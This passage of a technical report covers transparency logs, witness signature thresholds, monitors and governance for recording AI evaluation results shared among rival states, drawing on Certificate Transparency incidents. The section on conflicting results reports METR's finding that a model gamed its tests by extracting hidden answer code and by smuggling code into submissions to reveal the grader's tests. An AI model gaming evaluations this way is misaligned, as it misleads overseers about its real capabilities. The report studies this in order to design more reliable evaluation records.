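4. If the proof is valid, the witness stores the new checkpoint. If not, it can pass both checkpoints and the bad proof to an auditor.
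5. A reader asks the witnesses for their recent checkpoints, which they sign, and accepts the newest one with enough signatures.

The operator has to sign its checkpoint before it learns what the witness has stored. An operator that keeps two versions of the tree must therefore track which version each witness has seen, and a single mistake gives a witness two conflicting checkpoints signed by the operator.

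In a simulation with settings based on Certificate Transparency and a 100-millisecond delay on each message, enough witnesses accepted a checkpoint within about half a second. A reader then needed about 0.2 seconds to collect a new checkpoint.

#### The C2SP specification

Most witness software now follows the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* from C2SP (a community project for cryptographic standards). The operator collects the witnesses' signatures and attaches them to the checkpoint, so State C can receive a result, its inclusion proof and the signatures in one file and check everything offline.

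The operator's request contains the size of the last checkpoint the witness signed, a consistency proof from that size, and the new checkpoint. The witness checks the operator's signature, the old size and the proof before it signs the new checkpoint and adds the time. It needs to store only one checkpoint for each log.

Suppose a witness has signed State B's tree of seven entries. If the operator then submits State C's tree of seven, the witness refuses to sign it because the size is the same but the root is different. If the operator first adds two entries to State C's tree, the consistency proof against the witness's stored root fails because the new tree doesn't extend the one the witness signed.

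The witness must check and save each new checkpoint in a single step, before it replies. Otherwise, it might check a tree of seven entries and a tree of nine at the same time, save the nine, and then overwrite it with the seven. The operator could then get it to sign a different tree of nine. Restoring a witness from an old backup has the same effect, so even an honest government could sign two histories through carelessness.

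### How many signatures to require

Suppose there are *n* witnesses and a reader requires *k* signatures. (Here *k* is a number, not the hash k in the tree.) Up to *f* witnesses are dishonest, meaning they may sign anything or refuse to sign.

If two conflicting checkpoints each have *k* signatures, there are 2*k* signatures from only *n* witnesses. At least 2*k* − *n* witnesses must then have signed both. An honest witness never does that, so conflicting checkpoints are impossible if

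```
2k − n > f
```

The dishonest witnesses can also try to stop the log by refusing to sign. The other *n* − *f* witnesses must be able to supply the signatures on their own, so the log keeps running only if

```
k ≤ n − f
```

Some value of *k* satisfies both conditions only if *n* is at least 3*f* + 1. In the table, the two columns in the middle show whether each condition holds:

| n | f | k | 2k − n (must exceed f) | n − f (must be at least k) | Outcome |
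|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 5 | No split view, and the log keeps running |
| 9 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 | A split view is possible |
| 9 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 6 | Three witnesses can stop the log |
| 10 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 7 | No split view, and the log keeps running |
| 12 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 9 | As with ten, and one honest witness can be offline |

If two of seven witnesses are dishonest and sign both histories, each history still needs signatures from three honest witnesses. Two histories would therefore need six honest witnesses, but only five are honest.

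If three of the nine witnesses are governments acting as a bloc, requiring six signatures doesn't stop the operator from maintaining two histories. The operator can show one history to three honest witnesses and another to the other three. The bloc signs both, so each history gets six signatures. Requiring seven signatures prevents this, but the six honest witnesses can't reach seven without the bloc, so the bloc can freeze the log by refusing to sign whenever it dislikes a result.

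Adding a tenth witness solves the problem. With seven signatures required, the bloc needs four honest witnesses to sign each of the two histories, or eight in total, and there are only seven. Those seven are also just enough to keep the log running without the bloc.

Meiklejohn and colleagues prove the same threshold and also consider outages. If the bloc of three refuses to sign, all seven honest witnesses must be available. If each is online 99% of the time, independently of the others, all seven are online only 93% of the time. If the log instead has twelve witnesses and requires eight signatures, enough honest witnesses are online 99.7% of the time. The smaller group might still be acceptable, because an evaluation log adds few entries and the operator can try again an hour later.

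More witnesses may be dishonest than anyone assumed. If four of the ten are dishonest, they can help the operator produce two different histories. But anyone who later finds the two checkpoints can identify at least four witnesses that signed both.

#### Readers with different requirements

The calculation assumes that all readers use the same list of witnesses and the same *k*. If State B requires seven signatures and State C only five, their two sets need to overlap by only 7 + 5 − 10 = 2 witnesses, so a bloc of three could sign both histories. State C's lower requirement therefore weakens State B's protection as well as its own.

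A post on the mailing list for Sigsum, a log of signed checksums, points out that if two readers trust entirely different witnesses, the operator can show each set of witnesses a different tree and nobody will notice. State C therefore can't rely only on three allies as witnesses if State B doesn't recognise them.

#### Old checkpoints

An operator can also withhold new entries from some readers without creating a second history. Suppose State B checks the log for false statements. The operator keeps sending it the checkpoint with four entries, but sends State C one with seven. Every signature is valid and the two checkpoints are consistent, but State B never sees entries 4 to 6. Sigsum's design notes (2021) describe this attack and point out that afterwards there is no misbehaviour to prove. They suggest putting a time in each checkpoint for witnesses to check.

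C2SP witnesses add a timestamp from their own clocks to every signature. If State B accepts only checkpoints that seven of the ten witnesses signed after noon today, then any checkpoint it accepts includes every entry in any checkpoint that seven witnesses signed before noon. This is because at least one honest witness must have signed both checkpoints, and an honest witness would not sign a smaller tree after a larger one.

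The C2SP specification does not yet define how people who check the log should get such checkpoints. They may have to rely on the operator to fetch extra signatures, or ask the witnesses directly. Governments should insist on being able to ask the witnesses, because the operator has a motive to keep governments out of date.

### Witnesses and logs in operation

The first sizeable witness network used a program called OmniWitness. According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, the network covered logs for the Go programming language, Sigsum, Sigstore, Android software and Linux firmware, among others. Its volunteers found it hard to keep their software and lists of logs up to date.

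TrustFabric, the same team at Google, then built the ArmoredWitness, a small device with open-source hardware and software that a volunteer can plug in and leave running. TrustFabric gave 15 of them to people it trusts around the world. It counts all 15 as one "reputational unit" because one team backs them all. They would count as one witness in the formula above, since a flaw or a secret order that affected TrustFabric could affect all 15.

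Most of the newer witnesses are test systems. Google's TrustFabric runs a staging witness, a trial version of a production witness that transparency.dev describes as still in preparation. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes another, which has automatic monitoring but nobody on call if it fails at night. IPng Networks offers a testing witness, which it promises to support until December 2029, and a staging one. These witnesses take their lists of logs from a shared site, witness-network.org, so a log operator can ask several witnesses at once to cover its log.

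Rekor does not appear to require witness signatures yet. Sigstore's alpha announcement, *Rekor v2*, listed built-in witnessing as still to come, and when version 2 became generally available, Sigstore promised it "soon". NVIDIA writes as if version 2 already had it, but Sigstore doesn't seem to have announced finishing it. The public instance also still uses version 1 by default. OmniWitness covered Sigstore's log, but witness signatures protect users only if their software rejects entries without them.

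SCITT has no built-in witnesses, but one log can act as a witness for another. A draft by Mih (2026) describes how a SCITT log could register another log's checkpoints after checking that each is consistent with the last. If States A and B each run a log, each could witness the other's log this way. Both logs would then have at least one witness run by a state with a strong motive to find faults.

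States A and B couldn't yet rely on an established network to witness their log. They could run the existing software themselves, since a witness needs little more than a small server and a well-protected key. Deciding which other governments should join them is harder.

### Running the log in enclaves

Running the log in an enclave, as Sachde suggests, could make witnesses unnecessary if the hardware were perfect. Only the approved software could use the signing key, so the operator couldn't sign a second history.

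In his design, Google's key service holds the signing key, and the operator publishes the service's audit records so that outsiders can see any change to the rules for using the key. To sign something false, the operator would have to collude with both the cloud company and the processor's maker, exploit a flaw in the hardware, or hide a backdoor in the software. Signing costs a few cents per 10,000 signatures.

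For a company's log, this is a large improvement at little cost, and the operator doesn't have to wait for outside governments to sign. But States A and B would have to agree on a cloud company, and that company would be subject to some government's laws. If State A runs the log in its own building, it can copy or roll back the enclave's data, as with the run counter, and show each government a different copy.

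CORDE, which ties each user to one ledger, doesn't protect against this either. An enclave can detect a rollback only if someone outside the building keeps the latest checkpoint, which is a witness's job. Enclaves therefore work better as an addition to witnesses. States could run their witnesses in enclaves, so that someone who broke into a witness's server could not easily steal its key.

### Anchoring checkpoints in a public blockchain

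The operator could instead record each root in a public blockchain such as Bitcoin, a ledger of transactions that thousands of computers copy. A root is only 32 bytes, so it fits in one transaction. State C would accept a checkpoint only if it found the root there.

Recording roots in Bitcoin isn't enough, because the operator could record State B's root in one transaction and State C's in another, and each government would find the root it was looking for. The operator therefore has to link the transactions. Bitcoin lets the recipient of a payment spend it only once, so the operator can make each new transaction spend the payment from the previous one. If the agreement fixes the first transaction, only one chain of these transactions can follow it.

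State C also has to use the block headers to confirm that the chain of anchors is in the real blockchain. The headers are 80 bytes each and add up to about 4 megabytes a year. A new block appears roughly every ten minutes, and users often wait for six blocks before they rely on a transaction, so an anchor takes about an hour to settle.

The best argument for anchoring is that rivals don't have to agree on witnesses. States A and B may never agree on ten governments that both trust, but neither controls the public ledger. The anchors also show that a root existed by a certain date, even if no government saved the checkpoint.

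Anyone with most of a blockchain network's computing power could replace recent blocks, and a large state might be able to get that much for a short time. The log's operator also has to pay for transactions and protect the key that spends them. Some governments restrict cryptocurrencies and might refuse to base a treaty on one. Witness signatures arrive within seconds, and if something goes wrong, the governments know which parties signed. Anchoring the log in a blockchain, perhaps once a day, would be a reasonable backup for a log that already has witnesses.

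### A reader cut off from honest witnesses

Suppose State A controls State C's internet connection and blocks every honest witness. Dahlberg and colleagues accept that gossip can't help a reader whose messages all pass through the attacker. Witness signatures still protect State C if it already has the witnesses' public keys. State C requires seven signatures on a checkpoint and can check them offline. If three witnesses are dishonest, the operator would still need signatures from four honest ones.

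If State C can get only the bloc's three signatures, it knows that something is wrong, but it can't tell whether the operator is showing a false history, the other witnesses are offline or someone has cut a cable. It should treat the result as unproven and leave the model unapproved. State A can therefore delay a result that State C wants, but it can't get a false one accepted this way. State C loses this protection if it accepts three signatures, even temporarily.

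State C can still detect several faults on its own:

- A new checkpoint that isn't consistent with one it saved earlier, which means that the operator has changed its mind about the past.
- A registration whose deadline has passed without a result.
- A log that has stopped growing, or witness times that are days behind State C's own clock.

It can't detect a second history that the operator has shown it from the start and carefully maintained.

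However, the operator then has to keep State C isolated indefinitely, because State C's saved checkpoints become evidence as soon as it compares one with another government's. State C doesn't need the internet to do this. A root is 64 characters long in hexadecimal, so State C's ambassador could read it to State B's over the phone or take it to a meeting on paper.

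## Monitoring the log and acting on what it shows

Even when every government has the same log, someone has to read the entries. Witnesses don't, so they will sign a checkpoint that covers a false score or an overdue test. A monitor is a party that downloads every entry and looks for those faults in its contents.

### The daily routine

State C's monitor could do the following every day at noon:

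1. Fetch the latest checkpoint. Check the operator's signature and the signatures of at least seven of the ten witnesses, and reject the checkpoint if the witnesses' times are more than a day old.
2. Get a consistency proof from yesterday's checkpoint, to confirm that the log has only grown.
3. Download every new entry, add it to a local copy of the log and compute the root from that copy. If the root doesn't match the checkpoint, the operator has sent the wrong entries.
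4. Apply the rules for an evaluation log to the new entries, and check the deadlines of all open registrations.
5. If a rule fails, save the evidence, send a copy to another government and alert a named person.

The deadline check has to run even on days without new entries. A missing result adds nothing to the log, so a program that runs only when the log grows would not detect it.

The evidence should include the complete entries, their inclusion proofs and the checkpoint with its witness signatures. If the log stores only hashes, as Rekor does, the monitor should also fetch each statement as soon as its hash appears, before the institute can delete it.

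transparency.dev describes a program that already does most of this for the Go programming language. Go's log lists a hash for every published version of a code package. The program copies the whole log into a database, checks the copy against the log's root, and looks for any version that appears with two different hashes. To adapt it to another log, a programmer mainly has to change the download step and the rules.

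### Why searching the log is not enough

Suppose State C skips the download and uses the operator's search page to look up state-a-lab/model-1. The page returns entry 3, with the score of 12, but omits entry 8, where the same model scored 31. Entry 3 has a valid inclusion proof and the witnesses have signed the checkpoint. State C can't detect the omission from these checks, because a log can't provide proof that a search returned every matching entry.

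Sigstore says it dropped the search index from Rekor version 2 because the index ran only as a best-effort service in version 1. It plans to replace the index with a separate service that uses a verifiable index. Sigstore directs people who want to monitor the log to rekor-monitor, which Trail of Bits has updated for version 2.

A verifiable index is a second tree of hashes, arranged by search term. The hash of a subject determines a single leaf, which lists every entry with that subject. A search for model-1 would return the list "3, 8" with a proof linking it to the index's root. Leaving out entry 8 would change the root. If a subject had no entries, the proof would show an empty leaf.

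The operator could still build the whole index incorrectly and show everyone the same wrong root. At least one monitor therefore has to download the log, build the index independently and compare the roots. After that, other readers can search without downloading the log. An evaluation log would need indexes for the issuer, the hash of the weights and the registration number as well as the subject, since a search by subject could miss a bad score that the institute filed under "model-1-preview".

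State C could manage without an index for years, because an evaluation log would be small enough to download in full.

### Five rules for an evaluation log

| Fault | What the monitor looks for | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Overdue result | A registration past its deadline with no result, failure entry or extension | The machine broke down, or the operator refused the entry |
| Repeated run number | Two results from one enclave key that give the same run number | Someone restored the enclave from a backup |
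| Unlogged release code | A measurement that is missing from the log, appears only after the result, or was not in force | The institute used an emergency patch and logged it late |
| Impossible date | A claimed date that contradicts the beacon or a saved checkpoint | Someone set a clock wrongly |
| Two results for one model and test | Matching hashes for the weights, test code and tasks, but different outcomes and no correction | The settings differed, or the scores varied by chance |

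The date rule compares three times:

```
beacon number published  ≤  claimed date  ≤  first saved checkpoint with the result
```

In the running example, the outer two times are noon on 2 March and noon on 4 March, so the claimed date cannot be 1 March or 5 March. A result dated 3 March that first appeared on 20 March would still satisfy both inequalities, so the monitor should also flag any gap of more than, say, two days between the claimed date and the first checkpoint.

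The evidence for some of these faults proves more than the evidence for others. *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (Eskandarian, Messeri and colleagues, 2017) points out that a party checking a log's operator can produce cryptographic proof of misbehaviour, whereas a monitor that finds a suspicious certificate can't prove that anyone did wrong. Evidence about evaluation results falls between these two cases. Two genuine attestations with the same run number prove that someone rolled back or copied the enclave, or stole its key, but an overdue registration proves only that the log contains no result.

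#### When two results only seem to conflict

The fifth rule will probably cause the most false alarms. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same data. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to check its work. The time horizon depends on how METR counts such attempts:

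| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and counting it as success pushes the estimate beyond the range the test can measure reliably.

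If three institutes had logged these figures separately, the monitor would have raised an alert, and the scoring rules in the entries would have explained the difference. But METR's figures also depend on which attempts it detected as cheating, so two institutes could both count cheating as failure and still disagree about which attempts were cheating. Each entry should therefore give the number of attempts the institute flagged, with a salted hash of the list. The monitor should also compare confidence intervals. The intervals for 11.3 and 71 hours overlap, so such figures from two separate tests could both be honest estimates.

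The hacking test has the same problem. The sample entry counts a task as solved if the model's answer contains a secret string, even if the model found the string by breaking into the scoring program. An institute that counted those answers as failures might report 12 where another reported 31. In this test the lower figure would be misleading, because breaking into the scoring program is itself a kind of hacking.

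METR also discloses that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, although METR changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review. A registration should include any such right, so that if the result became overdue, State C would know to ask the laboratory as well as the institute.

When the settings and the scoring rule are the same, the only innocent explanation left is chance. If a single score has a standard deviation of 4 tasks, as in the earlier example, the difference between two scores has one of 4 × √2, or about 5.7. A gap of 6 tasks or more would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time. Scores of 12 and 31 differ by 19 tasks, or 3.4 standard deviations. Chance would produce a gap at least that large in about one of every 1,300 pairs.

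### What certificate monitors caught and missed

#### Symantec, 2015

On 14 September 2015, a certificate authority owned by the security company Symantec issued a precertificate for google.com that Google hadn't requested. Google found it in the logs, blocked it in Chrome and published the case four days later in *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015). The precertificate came from an internal test at Symantec and was valid for one day.

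Symantec then reported that it had issued 23 test certificates, covering five organisations, without the domain owners' knowledge. Google found several more in a few minutes using only the logs, according to its *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2015). Symantec then found a further 164 certificates for 76 domains in another audit. The browser maker Opera, one of the five organisations, learned about its own certificates only the week after Google's discovery, according to Opera's *Misissued certificates*.

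According to Mozilla, Symantec issued improper test certificates from 2009 to 2015, so the practice went on for about six years before the logs exposed it. *Quantifying Untrusted Symantec Certificates* (2018) puts their number at about 2,600 and describes what followed. Google required Symantec to log all its certificates. In January 2017 it emerged that Symantec had wrongly issued at least 30,000 certificates over several years, and that September Google announced a timetable for ending Chrome's trust in Symantec's certificates.

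State C's monitor should learn from Symantec's first reply. If the institute admits to one irregular result and calls it a mistake, the monitor should search all the institute's other entries before accepting that explanation.

#### 1.1.1.1, 2024 to 2025

Cloudflare runs a public service for looking up website addresses at the internet address 1.1.1.1. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. All twelve were in the public logs. Cloudflare operates logs itself and sells a monitoring service, but it did not notice them for 18 months.

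Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) lists three failures. Its monitor didn't raise alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. Cloudflare also has an enormous number of legitimate certificates, and it didn't filter alerts well enough for staff to review them all. Because of this noise, it had left alerts off for some of its domains.

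Outsiders found the certificates before Cloudflare did. Someone posted about them on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Cloudflare received private reports on 2 and 3 September, but its staff misjudged both and began investigating only after a third report, on a public mailing list.

The discovery also depended on luck. Microsoft trusted Fina by default, but Chrome, Apple and Mozilla didn't, so Fina had no reason under their rules to log anything. Most software that uses services like 1.1.1.1 doesn't require logging, so the certificates would still have worked in that software if Fina had kept them out of the logs.

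An evaluation log would have far fewer entries, but a monitor could still fail in all three ways. A rule written for percentages might skip a result measured in hours. If the monitor reported every difference between two scores, its staff would soon stop reading the alerts. A regular drill would help. The institute could register a fake test under a subject reserved for drills, let the deadline pass, and check whether every monitor raised an alert within a day.

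### How complete monitoring services are

Few domain owners download the logs themselves. Li, Lin and colleagues calculated in *Certificate Transparency in the Wild* (2019) that even the smallest useful set of logs grew by about 5 million records, or 28 gigabytes, a day. Domain owners therefore rely on services that download the logs and let people search them by domain.

Li and colleagues tested five of these services in October 2018 by searching for the certificates of the 1,000 most popular websites. Nobody had a complete list to compare with, so they combined the results from all five, which gave 382,051 certificates. The best service missed 12.6% of them and the worst missed 52.3%. The true figures could be higher, because all five might have missed the same certificate. The services missed a much smaller share of certificates for less popular sites, and in one group Censys, the best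 service, missed only 0.1%.

The causes were mostly ordinary. One service had left some records unprocessed for over a year, another seemed to mishandle precertificates, and a third had lost data while moving between systems. Some services also limited how many results a search could return.

In *Reliability of Monitors*, a discussion started by Kimura (2023), the findings were disputed by Andrew Ayer, who founded SSLMate, one of the services. He wrote that the researchers had read only the first page of SSLMate's multi-page results and had counted precertificates as missing when SSLMate had deliberately left them out as duplicates. He also said they couldn't show him any certificate missing from SSLMate that browsers would have accepted. Ayer has a business to defend, but his objections are specific, and the figure for SSLMate is probably much too high.

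A later study by some of the same researchers supports him in part. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Certificate Transparency Revisited*, queried six services every day for 52 days in early 2020 about nearly 4,000 domains. They found 964,050 certificates in total. Unlike the first study, theirs separates certificates that a service missed on some days from those it never returned:

| Service | Missing from the results for the top 1,000 sites, 2018 | Missed on at least one day, 2020 | Never returned, 2020 |
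|---|---|---|---|
| crt.sh | 14.4% | 8.4% | 0% |
| Google | 52.3% | 9.9% | 2.1% |
| Censys | 12.6% | 21.4% | 0.3% |
| SSLMate | 47.1% | 32.2% | 0% |
| Entrust | Not tested | 64.5% | 53.7% |
| Facebook | 34.0% | 65.7% | 39.9% |

SSLMate eventually returned every certificate. Most of its gaps came from searches that failed with an error message, so users would have known to try again. Facebook's service silently lost certificates when it split long results into pages, and Facebook fixed this after the researchers reported it. Google replied that its service wasn't a monitor as the Certificate Transparency standard defines one and that people shouldn't use it for detailed security analysis.

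Attackers could exploit some of these faults. Entrust's search was case-sensitive, so a search for www.facebook.com would have missed a false certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm". The institute could try the same trick by filing a score under "Model-1" instead of "model-1". A monitor should ignore capitalization when it compares names, and should also compare the hashes of the weights.

Sun and colleagues propose adding "watchers", programs that send the same query to several monitors and report any differences. Each check of one domain downloaded about 1.2 megabytes and took less than three minutes. State C could do something similar by asking two monitors how many results they have for each model.

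### Monitoring entries with hidden contents

A monitor can find some faults using only hashes. For example, the program that checks Go's log for duplicates doesn't need to open any packages, because two different hashes for the same version are already a fault.

A monitor can check most of the rules for an evaluation log even when the institute hides the score, tasks and prompts. For these checks, it needs to read the issuer, registration number, run number, deadline, measurement and dates. It can also check whether the institute reveals each hidden value on time and whether that value matches the commitment.

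Comparing two results works only if the institute reuses the salt for unchanged tasks and prompts, so the agreement should require this. Scores need a new salt each time. Otherwise, anyone could see when two models had the same score, and opening one score would let readers work out the others.

The monitor can't check whether a hidden value is a valid score or whether it is above the limit. The release code can check both before it hashes the value, and include "valid score, below limit" in the attested data.

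Encryption would let some monitors see more than others. The enclave could encrypt the full record for inspectors from States A and B and publish a hash of the encrypted file in the log. State C's monitor could confirm that the inspectors had received the right file, but would have to rely on them for its contents. Hiding details also slows any inquiry. Eskandarian and colleagues acknowledge this of their own method, which proves that a log has left out a certificate without revealing which one.

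### Who could monitor for a small state

State C could easily run the software itself, but it might struggle to find people who understand the alerts. Someone has to know whether a change in reasoning effort could explain a jump from 12 to 31, and has to be available when the alert arrives.

A group of third states could share one monitoring team, or pay a university or a security firm to monitor the log. One participant in the discussion of Li and colleagues' findings argued that users have no grounds for complaint unless a contract guarantees them complete results. State C's contract should therefore specify how quickly the monitor must process each entry and report each fault.

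State B would diligently monitor results on State A's models, but it might keep quiet about faults in results on its own models, so State C should use at least two monitors with different interests. Each could sign a short daily statement, such as "entries 0 to 8 checked, one alert", and register it in the log. If one reported an alert and the other didn't, State C would know where to look. The statements would also show later which monitor had missed a fault.

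Some faults are visible only to the parties involved. If someone steals the institute's key and logs a forged score, State C's monitor will see a valid signature. Only the institute knows that it never signed the score, so it should watch the log for its own name, just as domain owners watch for their domains. The laboratory should watch for the names of its models.

### Following one alert

Suppose the institute tests model-1 again in May. Entry 7 is the registration and entry 8 is the result, with 31 of 100 tasks solved. The weights, test code, tasks, scoring rule and readable settings all match those in entry 3, where the score was 12. The salted hash of the prompts differs, but the institute may have used a new salt.

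| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May, 12:10 | The monitor finds the two results, saves the evidence and sends a copy to State D |
| 12 May, 14:00 | An analyst checks the signatures and confirms that only the prompts could explain the difference |
| 12 May, 15:00 | State C halts new installations of the model and asks the institute whether the prompts changed, with a reply due by 19 May |
| 15 May | The institute replies that it rewrote the prompts; it won't publish them yet, but will show both versions to a neutral body |
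| 18 May | The neutral body hashes each version with its salt, gets the hashes in entries 3 and 8, and reports that the new prompts tell the model to plan each attack |

State C halts installations before hearing from the institute because it can easily reverse that step. In the 1.1.1.1 case, Cloudflare notified Fina and Microsoft 77 minutes after the report on the mailing list. Microsoft began blocking the certificates that evening, and Fina revoked the last of them the next morning. About six hours later, Fina explained that its staff had made an error when entering addresses for a test. Fina also said it had destroyed the private keys, but Cloudflare could not verify this. Unlike that claim, the institute's answer to State C can be checked against the log.

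The neutral body has to describe the change as well as confirm it. Otherwise the institute could add a comma to the prompts, get a different hash and claim to have run a different test.

State C can now dismiss the alert as a sign of dishonesty by the institute, because the two results came from different tests. But it has learned that the model solves 31 tasks when prompted well, which is a failing result, so it should withdraw its approval.

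If the prompts had been identical, State C would have confirmed a real conflict. Chance would have been a poor explanation for a gap of 19 tasks, so State C should have asked for both attestations and transcripts, and for a third test with observers from both states. If the institute hadn't replied by 19 May, State C should have left the alert open and relied on the worse score.

State C should register the alert, the reply and its decision in the log under the model's subject, even when it dismisses the alert. Other governments can then check State C's reasoning, and a later analyst can see how often the institute has offered the same excuse.

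## Running a log that rival states will accept

Suppose State A and State B are rivals that submit evaluation results to a shared log, and State C runs a monitor that checks it. The monitor can follow up an alert only while the log is online and both rivals still submit results. Before either rival agrees to use a log, it will ask whether the other could keep an entry out or shut the log down.

### Four ways to run the log

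| Arrangement | Who can block an entry | Who can halt the log | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neutral operator | The operator, or the government it answers to | The same two | States A and B, or the operator's government |
| One log run jointly, with both states signing every checkpoint | Either state | Either state | Both, in agreed shares |
| A log in each state, with receipts required from both | Either state can stop a result from counting, but can't hide it | Either state can halt its own log, and so stop new results from counting | Each state, for its own log |
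| An existing public log | The log's operator | The log's operator | The log's sponsors |

A neutral operator is the simplest choice, but it works only if the operator resists pressure. States A and B could keep submitting test entries to see whether they appear, but Hardenize's *Chrome Removes One Google Log Requirement from CT Policy* points out that such tests work only when there is no malice. An operator that wanted to please State A would publish every test entry and refuse the score of 31. Money is another source of pressure, so the two states should pay several years in advance.

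In a joint log, each state computes the root from its own copy of the entries before signing, so a hardware fault on one side shows up before anyone signs the wrong root. But either state can freeze the log by refusing to sign. Adding a third operator and requiring two of three signatures removes this veto. A dishonest operator could then sign a different history with each of the other two, however, so the log would still need outside witnesses.

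Joint operators also need rules for joining, leaving and settling disputes. Mplify's *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure Governance Reference Framework*, written for network services, has operators decide by consensus, with a quorum and a process for escalating disagreements. Two rival states may have nobody to escalate to, so their agreement should specify what happens to pending entries while a dispute lasts.

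If each state has a log, the institute needs a receipt from both, much as the browsers require under their two-operator rule. *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy* (Wilson, 2025) explains that Mozilla applies that rule too. If State A's operator refuses to log the 31, State B's log still contains it, and every monitor can see that it is missing from State A's. The agreement could allow two days for State A's log to add the entry. After that, State A would have to log the rule that the statement broke. If it gave no valid reason, State C should accept the single receipt.

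Rival states can use a public log such as Rekor for free, but they have no say in how it runs. Sigstore plans to replace each instance of Rekor version 2 periodically and freeze the old one shortly afterwards. That schedule suits software developers but might not suit a treaty.

The third arrangement is best for State C because neither rival alone can make an entry disappear. As a backup, the states could also record both logs' roots in a public log each week.

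### Choosing the witness states

If a log has ten witnesses and requires signatures from seven, any four witnesses acting together can halt it or help its operator show two conflicting histories. No bloc should therefore hold more than three seats. State A and its allies could hold three, State B and its allies three, and unaligned states four. The unaligned states should choose the witnesses for their four seats, and each rival should have a limited number of vetoes.

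Witnesses should be grouped by who controls them, whatever their nationality. A government that runs its witness on a server in State A, or depends on State A for its defence, counts as part of State A's bloc. If an unaligned witness later joins State A's alliance, that bloc would hold four seats, so the agreement should require that witness to be replaced.

Another option is to require signatures from each bloc separately. TrustBloc's *Witness Policy*, part of an open-source identity project, gives an example that requires at least 50% of the witnesses in each of two groups. That threshold would be too low for two rival blocs with four witnesses each, because two witnesses from each bloc could sign one history while the other four signed a different one, without any witness signing both. If the log required three of four from each bloc, at least two witnesses in each bloc would have to sign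 both histories for both to be accepted. But any two witnesses in the same bloc could halt the log by refusing to sign, which would give each bloc a veto.

Neither rule protects State C if the two blocs work together. Under the first rule, they have six signatures and need only one more for each history. State C can protect itself by also requiring signatures from three of the four unaligned witnesses. The blocs could then get two histories accepted only if at least two unaligned witnesses signed both. But State C would have to wait whenever two of the four were offline.

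### Replacing a witness

Old receipts must stay valid when a witness leaves. The log should therefore contain every version of the witness list, along with the tree size at which it took effect. Suppose list 1 applies up to 200 entries and list 2 from 201:

1. The operator adds list 2 to the log as entry 199, the last entry in a tree of 200.
2. Seven witnesses from list 1 sign the checkpoint for that tree.
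3. Readers require seven signatures from list 2 on every larger tree.
4. The departing witness destroys its private key, and the states archive its public key.

A receipt for entry 3 from a seven-entry tree still verifies against list 1. But years later, someone might collect seven old private keys and sign a false seven-entry tree. State C should also ask for a consistency proof from the old checkpoint to a current one, which the forger couldn't produce.

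Witnesses need new keys from time to time even if the membership stays the same. IPng Networks replaces the key of its testing witness every year.

### Public or restricted reading

Letting anyone read the log helps because State C can't predict who will find a fault. For example, outsiders reported the false certificates for 1.1.1.1 before Cloudflare noticed them. A restricted log also lets States A and B decide who can read it, and they might exclude a government that asks awkward questions.

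The argument for restricting a log is that it reveals things its users would rather keep private. SSLMate's *CT Redaction in Chrome 53* describes organisations that didn't want the names of their internal servers in a public log. Eskandarian and colleagues note that such an organisation can avoid logging by running its own certificate authority, but anyone who breaks into that authority can then intercept all the organisation's traffic. Similarly, a laboratory might test outside the log if registering a test revealed too much to its competitors.

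Eskandarian and colleagues propose logging private names as commitments, so that entries can be public without revealing the names. An evaluation log can hide its sensitive fields in the same way and stay open to every reader.

### What timing and counts reveal

A log can reveal a laboratory's activity even if it hides the contents of its entries. If State A's laboratory appears in six registrations in two weeks after a winter with few, its competitors will guess that a release is near. Birkholz and colleagues warn that even when a log keeps only hashes, comparing it with other stored data could reveal the order in which a company built, signed and uploaded its software.

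#### Batches at fixed times

The institute could collect each day's statements in a small separate tree and log only that tree's root, always at noon. On days without statements, it would log the hash of a random string. It would publish the statements on the first of each month. Readers would learn the number of tests up to a month late, but the daily roots would still prove the statements' dates. The release code could accept a two-step inclusion proof, from the registration to the daily root and from that root to the log.

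This delays the monitors. If a result due on 6 March is missing, State C may not find out until 1 April. The operator can't check statements it hasn't seen, so monitors have to apply the registration policy after publication. They also have to recompute every daily root, because the institute might leave out a bad result when it publishes the rest.

#### Dummy entries

Dummy entries hide the number of tests for longer. Suppose the institute registers exactly two tests a week, or 104 a year, of which 40 are real. If three real tests are ready in the same week, one has to wait. Each dummy also needs a result entry that looks like a real one.

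An institute that registers dummy tests could hide a failed test by calling it a dummy afterwards. Each registration should therefore include a salted hash of the word "real" or "dummy", and the release code should start only if the institute supplies a salt showing that the hash is of "real". The institute publishes all the salts a year later. Until then, monitors have to follow up on every overdue entry, including dummies.

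Dummy entries work only while the results are secret. Once the institute shows State C the score of 12 so that hospitals can use the model, everyone knows that the test was real. Most evaluation logs would probably do better with batches and no dummy entries.

### How Certificate Transparency logs have failed

Ayer, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, counts 23 failures from 2016 to 2025:

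| Failure | Cases | Cases that ended the log |
|---|---|---|
| The operator promised to add a certificate but didn't | 6 | 6 |
| The operator added certificates too late | 5 | 0 |
| The log was down for several days | 5 | 3 |
| The operator signed an inconsistent checkpoint | 4 | 4 |
| The operator lost data | 1 | 1 |
| An entry didn't match the tree | 1 | 1 |
| An attacker may have stolen the key | 1 | 1 |

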